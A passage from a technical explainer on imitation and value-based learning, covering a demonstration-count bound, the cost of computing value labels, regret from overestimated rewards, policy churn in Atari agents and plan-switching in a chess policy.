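$$\frac{16 \ln|\mathcal{R}| + 12 \ln(2/\delta)}{m}$$

With 1,024 rewards and $\delta = 0.05$, about 15,500 demonstrations bring this down to 1%. A similar bound with a slower rate holds if the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes.

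These proofs don't require similar questions to have similar answers, so they hold however often the best answer jumps. But the simple version of the learner is impractical to compute, because it keeps a weight for every reward, and a network with $N$ 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{32N}$ rewards. Joshi and colleagues hope that a practical approximation exists, but leave it as an open problem.

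### What it costs to maximise an estimate

Value labels take a lot of computation even when a program can produce them. Labelling ten million chess games took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. Training on the cart and pole was 37 times slower with the exact $Q$ loss than with squared error, because the planner had to solve a new problem whenever the network's output changed.

Choosing the best action is also slow. A chess policy can run its network on each legal move, but a policy with continuous actions has to search, as energy-based policies do, and the search may miss the best action.

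A thorough search can pick a bad action because the network overestimates its reward. Suppose a network predicts the reward in the worked example perfectly, except that it overrates actions between 0.29 and 0.31 by 1.5. These are only 1% of the actions, so the average error is 0.015, but at $x = 0$ the policy picks one of them and has a regret of about 0.9. The $2e$ bound still holds, because $e$ is the largest error, 1.5, but an engineer who looks only at the average would expect a far better policy. Such errors are most likely where the data contain few examples, including among the actions an expert avoids.

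Near-ties also make the chosen action unstable. If an update to the network shifts the predicted rewards by up to 0.01, the best action in the worked example can flip whenever $x$ is within 0.01 of zero. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues named this effect in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). They studied agents that learn the values of actions in Atari games and choose the action with the highest value, and found that the chosen action changed in a large fraction of game states within a handful of updates. The $2e$ bound implies that a flip between two nearly equal actions loses little reward at the step where it happens.

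Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced checkmate the same value, a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. In winning positions, their policy therefore often rated several moves as equally good and switched between plans without finishing any of them. In one game it could have forced mate in three moves, but chose a move that led to mate in five. Some won games ended in draws or even losses. The network's input also left out earlier positions, so its estimate was badly wrong when a repetition was about to end the game in a draw. They fixed the switching between plans by using Stockfish to choose the move whenever the top five moves all had predicted scores above 99%. Discounting could also break these ties. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per move, a mate in three is worth 0.970 and a mate in five 0.951, although the network would have to be accurate enough to distinguish them.
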